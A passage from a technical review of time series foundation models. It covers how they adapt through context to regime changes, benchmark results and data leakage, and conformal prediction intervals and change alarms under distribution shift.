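A model that adapts through its input avoids the label delay because each new observation enters the look-back window, or *context*, at the next forecast origin. Time series foundation models adapt only this way unless someone adds a correction such as ORCA.

### Forecasting a new series from its context

Foundation models forecast new series without retraining, which *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2026) calls *zero-shot* forecasting. All the information about the new series comes from the context. *CLOUDADV* (2026), a method for choosing the size of cloud servers, uses zero-shot forecasts because, according to the paper, they require no retraining when the workload changes, as no parameters were fitted to the old workload that could become out of date.

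The pretrained parameters determine how much recent data count relative to old data, so they can still be wrong for a series. A toy version of attention shows how fixed parameters can favour recent data. The forecast is a weighted average of the last 100 values. Each value's score is half its product with the latest value, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. In the step example without noise, the first 3 after a run of zeros gets 90 times the weight of each zero, and the forecast is 1.43. After five 3s the forecast is 2.48, while the plain mean of the last 100 values is 0.15. If the first 3 was an outlier and the next value is 0, all the scores are zero, so the weights are equal and the forecast falls back to 0.03.

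Real models have many layers and can learn better rules than this one. Some theorists interpret this learning from context as Bayesian updating of a prior stored in the parameters. Chen and Wang caution that these results rest on assumptions about the mix of tasks and the dependence between examples. A forecasting context is a single, often nonstationary series of dependent observations.

### A Bayesian average computed by attention

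*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to contexts that contain a change. The context is a sequence of input-outcome pairs (x, y). Up to an unknown changepoint, y = w₁ᵀx + ε, and afterwards y = w₂ᵀx + ε. The coefficient vectors w₁ and w₂ have normal priors with mean zero, the noise ε is normal, and all candidate changepoints are equally likely beforehand. If x is always 1, the problem is to forecast a series whose mean changes once, as in the step example.

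The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is an average over the candidate dates k:

ŷ = Σ αₖmₖ

Here mₖ is the forecast of a regression fitted only to the data after k, and αₖ is the probability that the change happened at k, given the data. The run-length method computes the same kind of average recursively. Dudley and colleagues show that a transformer can compute it in one pass, using running totals of xxᵀ, xy and y²:

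1. In the first layer, attention with equal weights averages these three quantities over all positions so far. A small network multiplies the averages by the number of positions to get totals, so it needs the position as an input.
2. In the second layer, one attention head per candidate date looks up the totals at that date. Subtracting them from the latest totals leaves the totals for the data since then.
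3. Two more layers turn these differences into a forecast and a probability for each candidate, and average the forecasts.

In the step example without noise, the running total of y is 0 at step 100 and 15 at step 105. Dividing the difference of 15 by the five observations gives the new mean of 3.

The paper's formula for αₖ includes only how well the regression fits the data after k, on the ground that the terms for the earlier data cancel. They don't, because each candidate date has a different stretch of data before it. As written, the formula favours the latest dates, which leave the fewest observations to explain. Five steps after the change, with the prior from the run-length example, it would give a change one step ago about 90 times the weight of the true date. The formula can be corrected by adding the missing terms, which are available from the running totals at k.

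The theorem states that for any tolerance, some transformer stays within that tolerance of the Bayesian average for all bounded inputs. The number of layers is fixed for a given tolerance, but the number of heads grows with the number of candidate dates. One head is enough if the date is known. If nothing is known about it, a context of 2,048 observations could need 2,047 heads, far more than transformers usually have.

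The theorem covers one changepoint and linear relations. It shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them or that any deployed model contains them.

### Tests on simulated changes

Dudley and colleagues then trained GPT-2-style transformers on sequences of 30 pairs, with the change at a random step between 10 and 20. They tested the models on 5,000 sequences in which the change always came at step 12. Some versions received information about the date as an extra input.

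| What the network is told | Before the change | At the change | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date, in advance | Lowest error | About the error of a forecast with no data | Improves as new data arrive |
| The date, once it has passed | Higher error | Large spike | Matches the first version after one step |
| Only that it lies between 10 and 20 | Higher error | Large spike | Needs several more observations |
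| Nothing | Higher error | Large spike | Needs several more observations |

The versions that were not given the date were less accurate even before the change, because they had to allow for the possibility that it had already happened. The last two versions behaved alike because every training sequence changed between steps 10 and 20, so the network given no information about the date could learn that range from training.

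The paper reports that the error spikes to almost ten times the baseline. If the new coefficients are independent of the old ones, as in the theorem, relying on the old ones should at most double the expected squared error of a forecast made with no data. The baseline in the tenfold figure is therefore probably lower than the error of a no-data forecast.

The network given the date in advance closely matched a regression on data from the current regime only, and the network given the range closely matched the Bayesian average. So in these tests, training found parameters that work about as well as the theorem shows is possible. The same held for sequences of 40 states in which each state depends on the previous one, a setting closer to forecasting.

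In another test, the new coefficients were roughly the old ones with their signs reversed. The network used data from the old regime to forecast in the new one, again about as well as the best Bayesian method. The theorem's construction can't do this because it treats the regimes as unrelated.

A pretrained model still has built-in assumptions about how often the data change, but they come from its training series instead of a hazard rate that the forecaster sets. In the experiments with 30 pairs, each sequence had exactly one change, at or before step 20. A network that had learned this pattern perfectly would miss a second change at step 25 and keep using the data from before it.

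### Telling the model when a change will come

Some changes, such as a new law or a central bank's announcement, have known dates. Dudley and colleagues tested whether adding the date as an input helps TabPFN, an existing model that reads example rows of a table and then predicts one column from the others.

The first test used data on infectious diseases in Thailand from 1980 to 2021, when health policy changed several times. Each episode was a window of 30 observations around a policy change. The model received the other episodes as examples, along with the target episode up to the forecast origin, and predicted the next three values. Adding the distance to the policy change as an input cut the mean absolute error by about 25% at origins just before the change, where the forecast extended past it. The advantage faded once the context contained enough data from after the change.

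All versions of the model, including the one without the date, received an indicator of whether the policy was expected to push cases up or down. The 25% is therefore how much the date helps a forecaster who already knows the direction. The date alone helps less at first. In the step example, a forecaster who knows that the mean will change at step 101, but not in which direction, should still forecast 0 for that step. The date helps one step later, when the forecaster has seen a single observation of 3 and can discard the old data and forecast 2.70. The run-length method, which isn't given the date, forecasts 0.43.

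The second test forecast the next day's US federal funds rate and S&P 500 index. The extra input was the number of business days to or from the nearest statement by the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. It lowered the average error for both series, and a plain count of days did slightly better than a version encoded as sines and cosines. The statement dates came from historical records, which also list emergency meetings such as the two in March 2020. If the study included those, the model had information about the timing of surprise rate cuts before anybody could have known about them.

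Older foundation models could use outside variables only after fine-tuning, if at all. According to *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), the newest ones infer from the context how these variables affect the target. *t0* (2026) describes a model that takes past and known future values of outside variables as input. The model ranked third among the zero-shot models compared on two large benchmarks, GIFT-Eval and fev-bench, and had its largest margins on tasks with outside variables.

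### Accuracy on benchmarks

Foundation models are now more accurate on average than models fitted to each dataset. Chen and Wang report GIFT-Eval results from July 2026 on 97 tasks. The score is the error of the whole predicted distribution relative to that of a rule that repeats the last season, so the rule scores 1 and lower is better. Chronos-2 scored 0.485, TimesFM-2.5 0.490 and Moirai-2.0 0.516. The best baseline in their table, a neural network called N-BEATS that was trained for the task, scored 0.816, and automatically selected ARIMA models scored 0.912. The table shows only part of the leaderboard, so other trained networks may score better.

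*Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) tested six models on three datasets. Two of the datasets, the load on Poland's power grid in 2024–25 and second-by-second vehicle counts at a Romanian junction, were too recent or obscure to be in any known training collection. The table shows the average absolute error as a percentage of the mean of forecast and outcome.

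| Series | Horizon | Chronos-2 | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish electricity | 12 hours | 3.9 | 14 |
| Polish electricity | 672 hours | 6.4 | 19 |
| Road traffic | 10 seconds | 17 | 22 |
| Road traffic | 1,800 seconds | 28 | over 65 |
| S&P 500 fund | 252 trading days | 8.6 | 9.7 |

The baselines were weak. The study did not include a rule that repeats last week's values, which is hard to beat for electricity. At the longest traffic horizon, predicting the mean of the context gave about half the error of ARIMA. For the fund's price one day ahead, a random walk with drift had about the same error (0.79%) as Chronos-2 (0.82%).

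Longer contexts helped up to a point. In day-ahead forecasts for Polish electricity, Chronos-2's error fell from 6.7% with 120 hours of context to 4.4% with 624. In minute-ahead traffic forecasts, TimesFM's error fell from 36% to 21% as the context grew from 180 to 1,260 seconds, then rose to 22.5% at 2,460. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) also found that models with short contexts can miss a repeating pattern. A forecaster who shortens the context to drop an old regime may therefore lose the seasonal pattern too.

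These averages do not show how fast a model recovers from a break. *Position* proposes measuring this as the number of steps after a break until the error returns to its earlier average, because a model that sees only the history of a series cannot foresee an outside intervention. The measure is unreliable for noisy data because it uses the error at a single step. In the step example, a frozen forecast of 0 has a squared error below 1 about once in 44 steps after the change, purely by chance, so the frozen model "recovers" after about 44 steps on average although it never adapts. Averaging the errors over many breaks would avoid this problem.

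### Simple patterns that the models miss

Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on *SimpleTimeBench*, a set of artificial series from 28 processes such as straight lines, sine waves and exponential growth. Many are trivial to forecast with the right formula. The table shows two measures averaged over the trending and periodic series.

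| Measure | Ideal | Chronos-2 | Toto | Moirai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull towards the historical mean | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Movement of the true series relative to the forecast | 1 | 1.90 | 1.88 | 2.20 |

The forecasts stayed too close to the historical mean, and the true series moved about twice as much as predicted. The models were especially slow to follow exponential growth. Equilibrium-correction models fail after a location shift because of the same pull towards the past mean, so this bias is a warning sign for changing data. But SimpleTimeBench doesn't measure recovery from a shift, and it treats its randomly timed jumps in level as unpredictable.

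The models also made little use of a second series that revealed the target's future. On random walks, Ghoroghchian and colleagues gave Chronos-2 an exact copy of the target, shifted to show its future values, but the model's error relative to repeating the last value fell only from 1.02 to 0.98. Results on real data were similar. Water levels at two gauges on the Delaware River follow each other about 14 hours apart. Adding the other gauge's readings cut the error of DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters, by 24% and that of Chronos-2 by 6%. The two ended up with almost equal errors (6.69 and 6.74) because Chronos-2 had been much more accurate without the extra readings.

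This limits how much known event dates can help. Dudley and colleagues tested them with TabPFN, which reads every input as a column of a table. They would help less with a model that largely ignores its extra inputs.

Fine-tuning Chronos-2 on one weakness at a time reduced that weakness. Training it on exponential series improved several measures on such series by more than 50%, so normalising the context does not make exponential growth impossible to forecast. Training it on pairs with a leading series reduced its errors on such pairs by 17–24%. Training it on all 28 processes at once brought only marginal gains. Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect a limit in the architecture, but say that longer fine-tuning or a different optimisation strategy might help.

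### When classical methods overtake

In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, Jerome and Simon (2026) asked how much training data a classical method needs to match a zero-shot foundation model. They compared versions of Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama with four classical methods: repeating the last season, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They trained the classical methods on between 2% and 100% of the available data.

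| Result | Datasets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation models ahead at every training size | 16 | Electricity, road traffic, pedestrian counts, influenza |
| Classical methods overtake with 5% of the data or less | 6 | Exchange rates, weather, river flow, wind power |
| Classical methods overtake with 20% or more | 8 | Hospital data, tourism, Covid deaths |

On two of the last eight datasets, the foundation models were ahead again when the classical methods used all the data. The six early cases are mostly smooth series that change little from one step to the next compared with their overall range, which makes simple extrapolation hard to beat. For exchange rates, repeating the last five days gave 7% lower error than the best foundation model. This fits the finding that foundation models predict values too close to the historical mean, though Jerome and Simon did not test that explanation.

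Foundation models did best when data were scarce. On ten seasonal datasets with fewer than 700 training observations, no classical method beat them when less than 20% of the history was available, often because there were too few data to fit one. With more data, classical methods overtook them on five of the ten. Simple features of the series, such as length and seasonality, did not predict the outcome for the 30 datasets. A classifier based on these features was right 40% of the time, while always guessing the most common result would have been right 53% of the time. Jerome and Simon therefore recommend a small trial on 5–10% of the data in most other cases.

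Fine-tuning a small set of added parameters improved on the best zero-shot forecast by a median of only 0.6%. It made forecasts more than 5% worse on 11 datasets, and 52% worse on one short weekly series.

The design probably understates how well the classical methods perform. Their parameters were fitted on the first 60% of each record and then held fixed. The next 20% served only as context, and the last 20% was the test period. Refitting the methods at each forecast origin, as forecasters normally do, could have moved some of the crossing points earlier.

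### Test data that the model has already seen

Many of these 30 datasets are long-standing public benchmarks, so a foundation model may have trained on some of them. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traced the data behind 22 published models and identified 401 datasets, only 6% of which had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models. Renaming and rescaling make overlaps hard to find. For example, one electricity dataset appears under three names in different collections.

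They distinguish two kinds of leakage. In *direct* leakage, the pretraining data included the test series. They analyse an experiment by Aksu and colleagues, who compared a version of Moirai trained without any test data with an older version whose training data included 0.1% of the test data. The older version's average percentage error was lower by 8 points at short horizons, 15 at medium and 29 at long ones. The gap was 4 points for the smallest model and 34 for the largest.

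These figures are less precise than they look. The two versions were trained on different collections of data, so the overlap may not explain the whole gap. In Meyer and colleagues' summary, the figures for one traffic dataset at short and medium horizons are identical to those for another at medium and long horizons, which suggests a copying error. One comparison on the first of these datasets accounts for a third of the long-horizon average.

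In *indirect* leakage, the training data include other series from the test period that were affected by the same events. This matters most for tests of how models handle sudden change, since a large shock affects many series at once. Meyer and colleagues trained a small transformer on seven national share indices and some unrelated series, and tested it on the S&P 500 in 2020. When the training data ended in December 2019, the mean absolute error up to the start of May was 217 points. When the other indices ran to the end of 2020, it was 190, or 12% lower. The model with leakage had the lower error in eight of ten runs, but its advantage disappeared after the crash. In an experiment on public transport in Madrid, where almost all the training series were closely related to the target, indirect leakage cut the error by 43%.

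A foundation model trained on data from after 2020 may seem to adapt quickly to the pandemic because other series in its training data already covered it. A fair test needs data from after the training cutoff of every model compared. The benchmark *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) keeps adding such data.

Newer data can also be harder or easier to forecast for reasons unrelated to leakage, as *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) points out. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) uses a control to separate leakage from difficulty. It tested two language models on data from before and after their knowledge cutoff, and their errors were about 13% higher on the later data. The errors of two time series foundation models, which could not have seen either period, changed by less than 2%. The later period was therefore not much harder,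 and the language models had probably benefited from leakage.

A series can still be familiar to a pretrained model when the test period comes after the pretraining data. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) finds that the advantage from pretraining on similar data remains even when the test data are free of contamination. That advantage is legitimate if the user's series resembles the pretraining data, but it may not carry over to other series. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) finds that zero-shot accuracy depends strongly on how closely the statistical properties of the series match those of the pretraining data.

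## Prediction intervals and alarms when the data change

The forecasts discussed so far have mostly been single numbers. A grid operator also needs a range that contains tomorrow's demand nine times out of ten, and an alarm when the forecasts become unreliable. Conformal prediction can provide both from a model's past errors, without assuming that the noise follows a normal or any other particular distribution. It does assume that the order of the data carries no information, which is no longer true when the regime changes.

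### Intervals from past errors

*Split conformal prediction* works with any trained forecaster:

1. Set aside past observations that the forecaster did not train on, called the *calibration set*.
2. Compute a *score* for each of them, such as the absolute forecast error.
3. For a 90% interval, find the value that 90% of these scores do not exceed, and extend the interval that far on either side of the next forecast.

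The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that the joint distribution of the observations is the same in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Gibbs and Candès (2021) give the argument in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Suppose the calibration set has 99 scores and the interval uses the 90th smallest. If the data are exchangeable, the next score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, and the interval contains the outcome when that rank is 90 or lower. The coverage is therefore 90% however bad the forecaster is, although a bad forecaster gets wide intervals.

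Time series are rarely exchangeable, even within one regime, because neighbouring values resemble each other. This does limited harm if the series is stationary. *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, coverage still approaches the target as the training and calibration sets grow. Dependence also affects how much observed coverage differs from the target by chance. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026) work out this effect in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, and a forecaster needs to know it before treating a run of misses as a sign of change.

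A change of regime lowers coverage much more. In the step example, a frozen forecast of 0 has a 90% interval of about ±1.64. After the mean moves to 3, that interval contains only 9% of the outcomes. The new scores are larger than most of the old ones, so their ranks are no longer evenly spread.

*Forecasting Against a Published Ceiling* (2026) reports that, in forecasts of university intake in Vietnam, intervals calibrated on 2024 data to cover 90% of outcomes covered 74.6% in 2025, after the regulations had changed. Bands of constant width covered 83.3% on average, but coverage was 92.0% in one fifth of the cases and 65.8% in another.

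### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès proposed correcting the intervals with a single number. *Adaptive conformal inference* (ACI) replaces the fixed target miss rate α, here 0.1, by a working level αₜ that changes after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. The next interval extends to the 1 − αₜ₊₁ quantile of the calibration scores. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and widens the next interval, while a hit raises the level by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when one interval in ten misses.

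The long-run guarantee follows from two facts. If the level falls below 0, the method outputs the whole number line, which cannot miss, so the level must rise again. If it goes above 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates also gives

αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ × (tα − number of misses so far)

The left side is bounded, so the number of misses can never stray far from tα. Dividing by γT after T steps gives

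|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT)

This bound holds for any sequence of data, even if the regime changes. With γ = 0.005 and α₁ = 0.1, the right side is 181/T, so the bound guarantees a miss rate within one percentage point of the target only after 18,100 steps, or about two years of hourly data.

The table below shows the approximate coverage of the next interval around a frozen forecast of 0 in the step example. Two of the methods recalibrate on the last 100 scores at every step, and one of these also uses ACI. The ACI figures are based on the average path of the level.

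| Observations since the change | Fixed interval | Recalibrated | Recalibrated, with ACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 9% | 22% | 41% |
| 20 | 9% | 51% | 75% |
| 50 | 9% | 80% | 91% |
| 100 | 9% | 90% | 95% |

ACI recovers faster, but its first ten intervals still mostly miss. After 100 steps its intervals are too wide, because the level has risen back to only about 0.05. Over those 100 steps it covers about 80% of the outcomes.

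ACI also doesn't correct the forecast. An interval around a forecast of 0 must be ±4.28 to cover 90% of outcomes in the new regime, which is 2.6 times as wide as a 90% interval around the correct mean. Gibbs and Candès therefore also recommend refitting the forecaster on recent data.

Intervals can have correct average coverage and still be useless. Suppose the calibration set stays fixed at the 100 scores from the old regime. The level then falls below 0 after about 29 steps, and from then on roughly five intervals in six are infinitely wide. The others reach only as far as the largest old score and cover about 38% of their outcomes, so average coverage over all the intervals is 90%.

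Delayed outcomes make this worse. Gibbs and Candès designed the update for outcomes that arrive at every step, and left delayed ones as an open problem. If a forecaster applies the update unchanged to intervals for 96 steps ahead, the intervals for steps 101 to 196 are all issued before the change, so 91% of them miss and the level falls to about −0.29. The level then rises by 0.0005 per hit, so the intervals stay infinitely wide for almost 600 steps.

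### How the tests averaged over breaks

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the daily volatility of twelve share prices, using a standard volatility model refitted on the last 1,250 trading days. ACI's coverage stayed within the range that chance alone would produce on all twelve stocks. They show results for four, chosen because the non-adaptive intervals clearly failed on them. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, those intervals failed during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI also maintained its coverage in a replay of the 2020 US election in which counties reported by time zone, while coverage without adaptation dropped at each change of zone.

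The stock test measured coverage over 500 days at a time, so it gives little information about the days just after a break. In the step example, the change causes at most about 11 extra misses for ACI. That lowers average coverage over 500 steps by about 2 percentage points, not much more than its random variation of 1.3 points.

ACI's coverage swung much further from 90% when the score was the raw error than when it was the error divided by the predicted volatility. Dividing by the volatility kept the distribution of scores roughly stable.

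### What later versions improve

The step size γ has to suit the rate of change. Gibbs and Candès's bound on the coverage error is smallest when γ is proportional to the square root of the distance the ideal level moves per step. Nobody knows that distance in advance, so their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), introduced DtACI, which runs several step sizes side by side and weights them by past performance, much as fixed share does with forecasters.

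*Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) compared these methods on simulated series of 1,500 steps with one changepoint. Plain conformal intervals recovered slowly after the changepoint. ACI and DtACI restored coverage mainly by widening every interval, including those for inputs where the outcome was easy to predict.

A constant step size also has a drawback when the data are independent draws from one distribution, because the intervals still widen and narrow after every outcome. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows how much of this is unavoidable. Perfect 90% intervals would produce 1,000 misses in 10,000 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 30. ACI keeps the count within a fixed distance of its target however long the series is, so it has to react to misses that happen by chance.

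Gui and colleagues prove that a method can limit the number of excess misses on any data and still match ordinary conformal prediction on independent data, up to a constant factor, if the limit grows at least as fast as √T, the scale of chance variation. A tighter limit gives a stronger long-run guarantee but forces larger errors in coverage at individual steps. Their method uses ordinary conformal intervals except when doing so would break the limit.

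The step size can also shrink over time, but this slows the response to late changes. For example, with scores between 0 and 1 and a step size of 1/√t applied directly to the interval's half-width, increasing the half-width by 0.25 takes 3 misses around step 100 and 28 around step 10,000.

Other work bounds the coverage error when regimes do change. In *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026), the total error grows with the sum of the square roots of the regime lengths. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives about 32 for one regime of 1,000 steps and 100 for ten regimes of 100 steps. *SPACE* (2026) calibrates only on blocks of data that pass a test for belonging to the current regime. Its theory assumes that the reference block, which is the most recent one, lies entirely within that regime, but this is false just after a break.

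### Betting against exchangeability

Conformal scores can also raise an alarm. CUSUM needs the distribution of the data before and after a change, whereas a *conformal test martingale* needs only exchangeability before it. The method is a repeated bet:

1. Rank each new score among all the scores so far. The *p-value* is the share of scores at least as large as the new one, with ties broken at random. Under exchangeability, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.
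2. Start with a capital of 1. After each p-value p, multiply the capital by εp^(ε − 1), where ε is a number between 0 and 1.
3. Raise an alarm when the capital reaches 20.

With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. If the p-values are evenly spread, the multiplier averages 1, so the bet is fair. A sequence of fair bets is called a martingale. Jean Ville proved that if a bettor makes fair bets and cannot go into debt, the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The forecaster can therefore check for an alarm after every observation without raising the overall risk of a false one. *Betting on Moments* (2026) notes that the bets may depend only on the p-values, because no bet based on the full data can both be fair under exchangeability and ever gain anything.

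With ε = 0.5, the capital typically shrinks by about 18% per step while nothing changes, so a capital of 1 falls to around 4 billionths after 100 steps. If a jump then makes every new score larger than all the old ones, the alarm typically takes about 20 observations, compared with two if the capital were still 1.

*Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) describes martingale tests based on CUSUM and a related procedure, which limit how often false alarms occur rather than the chance that one ever occurs. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses such martingales to decide when a model needs retraining.

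An alarm is evidence only that the scores are not exchangeable. Errors that are correlated over time can trigger it even if the regime never changes and the forecasts remain as accurate as before.

### An adapter that monitors its own errors

This weakness matters in practice because the stream of errors from an online adapter seems ideal for monitoring. *The Premise Is the Problem*, from October 2026, tested this kind of monitoring on three frozen foundation models (TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5) and five benchmark series (ETTh2, ETTm1, weather, electricity and traffic). The adapter was a Kalman filter that tracked 192 numbers, a slope and an intercept for each of the 96 forecast steps. Each score was the sum of one forecast's 96 squared errors, each divided by the variance the filter predicted for it. A conformal test martingale monitored these scores, and an alarm made the filter adapt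 faster for 50 steps.

On the original series, with no artificial change or corruption, all 135 runs of the three main monitored versions raised alarms. The full version raised a median of 42 alarms per run.

A simulation isolated one cause of false alarms, the overlap between forecasts. Forecasts issued one step apart share 95 of their 96 outcomes, so their scores are nearly the same sum. Scores k steps apart have a correlation of (96 − k)/96. Neighbouring scores are more alike than distant ones, so the sequence is not exchangeable even when the noise is independent and nothing changes. The simulation had 60 runs of 20,000 steps and scored the forecasts with the true noise level. At most 3 runs should have raised a false alarm. When every forecast got freshly drawn outcomes, 2 or 3 did. When forecasts shared outcomes, as they do in reality, 58 or 59 did. With the adapter learning, 1 or 2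 runs raised a false alarm with fresh outcomes and 54 or 55 with shared outcomes.

A separate simulation without shared outcomes showed that the adapter's learning can also cause false alarms. While the filter was still estimating the noise, its scores rose slowly, and the monitor raised an alarm in all 60 runs. A longer warm-up of 2,000 steps prevented these alarms.

Neither cause fully explains the results on real series. Even without an adapter, the frozen models' errors triggered the alarm in all 45 runs. Forecast errors on real series are already correlated over time, and the shared outcomes and the adapter can increase that correlation.

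The alarms were also nearly useless for detecting real changes. The researchers shifted all outcomes by a fixed amount, starting 60% of the way through the test period. With a large shift, the adapter's scores on the four series other than weather were 7 to 42 times their usual size over the first 96 steps. Over the next 96 steps they fell to 0.11 to 0.33 times their usual size, because the adapter had adjusted to the shift and overcorrected. The frozen model's scores stayed about 130 times their usual size for at least 2,000 steps. After a shift a third as large, the frozen model's scores stayed 14 to 17 times their usual size.

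### Was the adapter worth protecting?

With immediate feedback, the adapter beat the frozen model in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and series. The researchers also tested two kinds of feedback that a deployed system could have. When the adapter waited 96 steps for complete outcomes, it did worse than the frozen model in all 15 combinations, and its median error was 60% higher. When each new observation supplied one outcome for each of the last 96 forecasts, it did worse in 14 combinations, and its median error was 34% higher.

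This result concerns only one adapter. Under the same 96-step delay, ORCA, the error-correcting method from the work on pretrained models, beat the frozen model in all 12 combinations without weather data. The Kalman adapter's memory was probably too short, since fixing its forgetting factor at 0.999 reduced its median loss under that delay from 60% to 5%.

The adapter still helped after a real change. With complete but delayed outcomes, its error after the smaller shift was 0.17 to 0.70 times the frozen model's on every series except weather, where it was 2 to 36 times the frozen model's.

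### Three repairs

If the monitor uses only every 96th forecast, no two scores share an outcome. The researchers proved that this restores the guarantee in the simulation with the true noise level. On the real series, the number of runs with an alarm fell from 45 of 45 to 11 with immediate feedback and 10 with delayed feedback. Most of that drop comes from checking less often, because alarms per thousand scores fell only from 3.5 to 2.0 with immediate feedback. The monitor also became slow to detect lasting shifts. Its first alarm took a median of 640 to 8,437 steps, depending on the version and the size of the shift, and by then the adapter had long since adjusted to the shift.

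The frozen model does not adapt to the shift, so the shift remains visible in its errors. The researchers ran a detector on every 96th of its scores, restarting the detector after each alarm. Within 960 steps of the smaller shift, it raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs, and in none of the matching runs without a shift. The same detector raised no alarms on the adapter's scores. In live use, the median delay was 405 steps with immediate feedback and 501 with delayed feedback. The detector's formal limit on false alarms still doesn't apply, because the frozen model's errors are also correlated.

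Even with an earlier alarm, the right response depends on the cause. A lasting shift in the recorded outcomes may come from a real change, which the adapter should follow, or from a faulty sensor, which it should ignore. The table shows the error relative to the adapter with no monitor after two possible responses, each lasting 480 steps.

| Response to an alarm | Faulty outcomes, immediate | Faulty outcomes, delayed | Real change, immediate | Real change, delayed |
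|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop updating the adapter | 1.14 | 1.10 | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| Use the frozen model's forecasts | 0.67 | 0.70 | 6.66 | 1.99 |

Switching to the frozen model cut the error by about a third when the outcomes were faulty, but roughly doubled it or more when the change was real. Stopping the updates raised the error in every case.

The original response to an alarm, among other changes, quadrupled the filter's uncertainty about its coefficients, so the next errors could change them a lot. On the weather series with immediate feedback, three consecutive steps with extreme errors then made the forecasts diverge in every run on two of the three models. Across all settings, 60 of 450 runs diverged. Only 1 diverged with a limited version that removed the quadrupling and prevented new alarms from extending the 50-step response. The limited version raised slightly more alarms than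 the original, a median of 54 per run, so the improvement came from making false alarms less harmful. Under delayed feedback, both versions diverged in 2 runs, and the limited version was still less accurate than the frozen model on weather.

The researchers also tried combining the adapter and the frozen model without an alarm, weighting them by their accumulated errors. With delayed feedback and no artificial shift, the combination's error was within 0.3% of the frozen model's in the median run and 18% higher in the worst. After the smaller shift, its error was 0.18 to 0.68 times the frozen model's on every series except weather, where it was at most 1.18 times. The combination does not protect against faulty outcomes, because they also determine the weights. When the researchers shifted a block of the outcomes it learned from, its forecasts became worse than the frozen model's.
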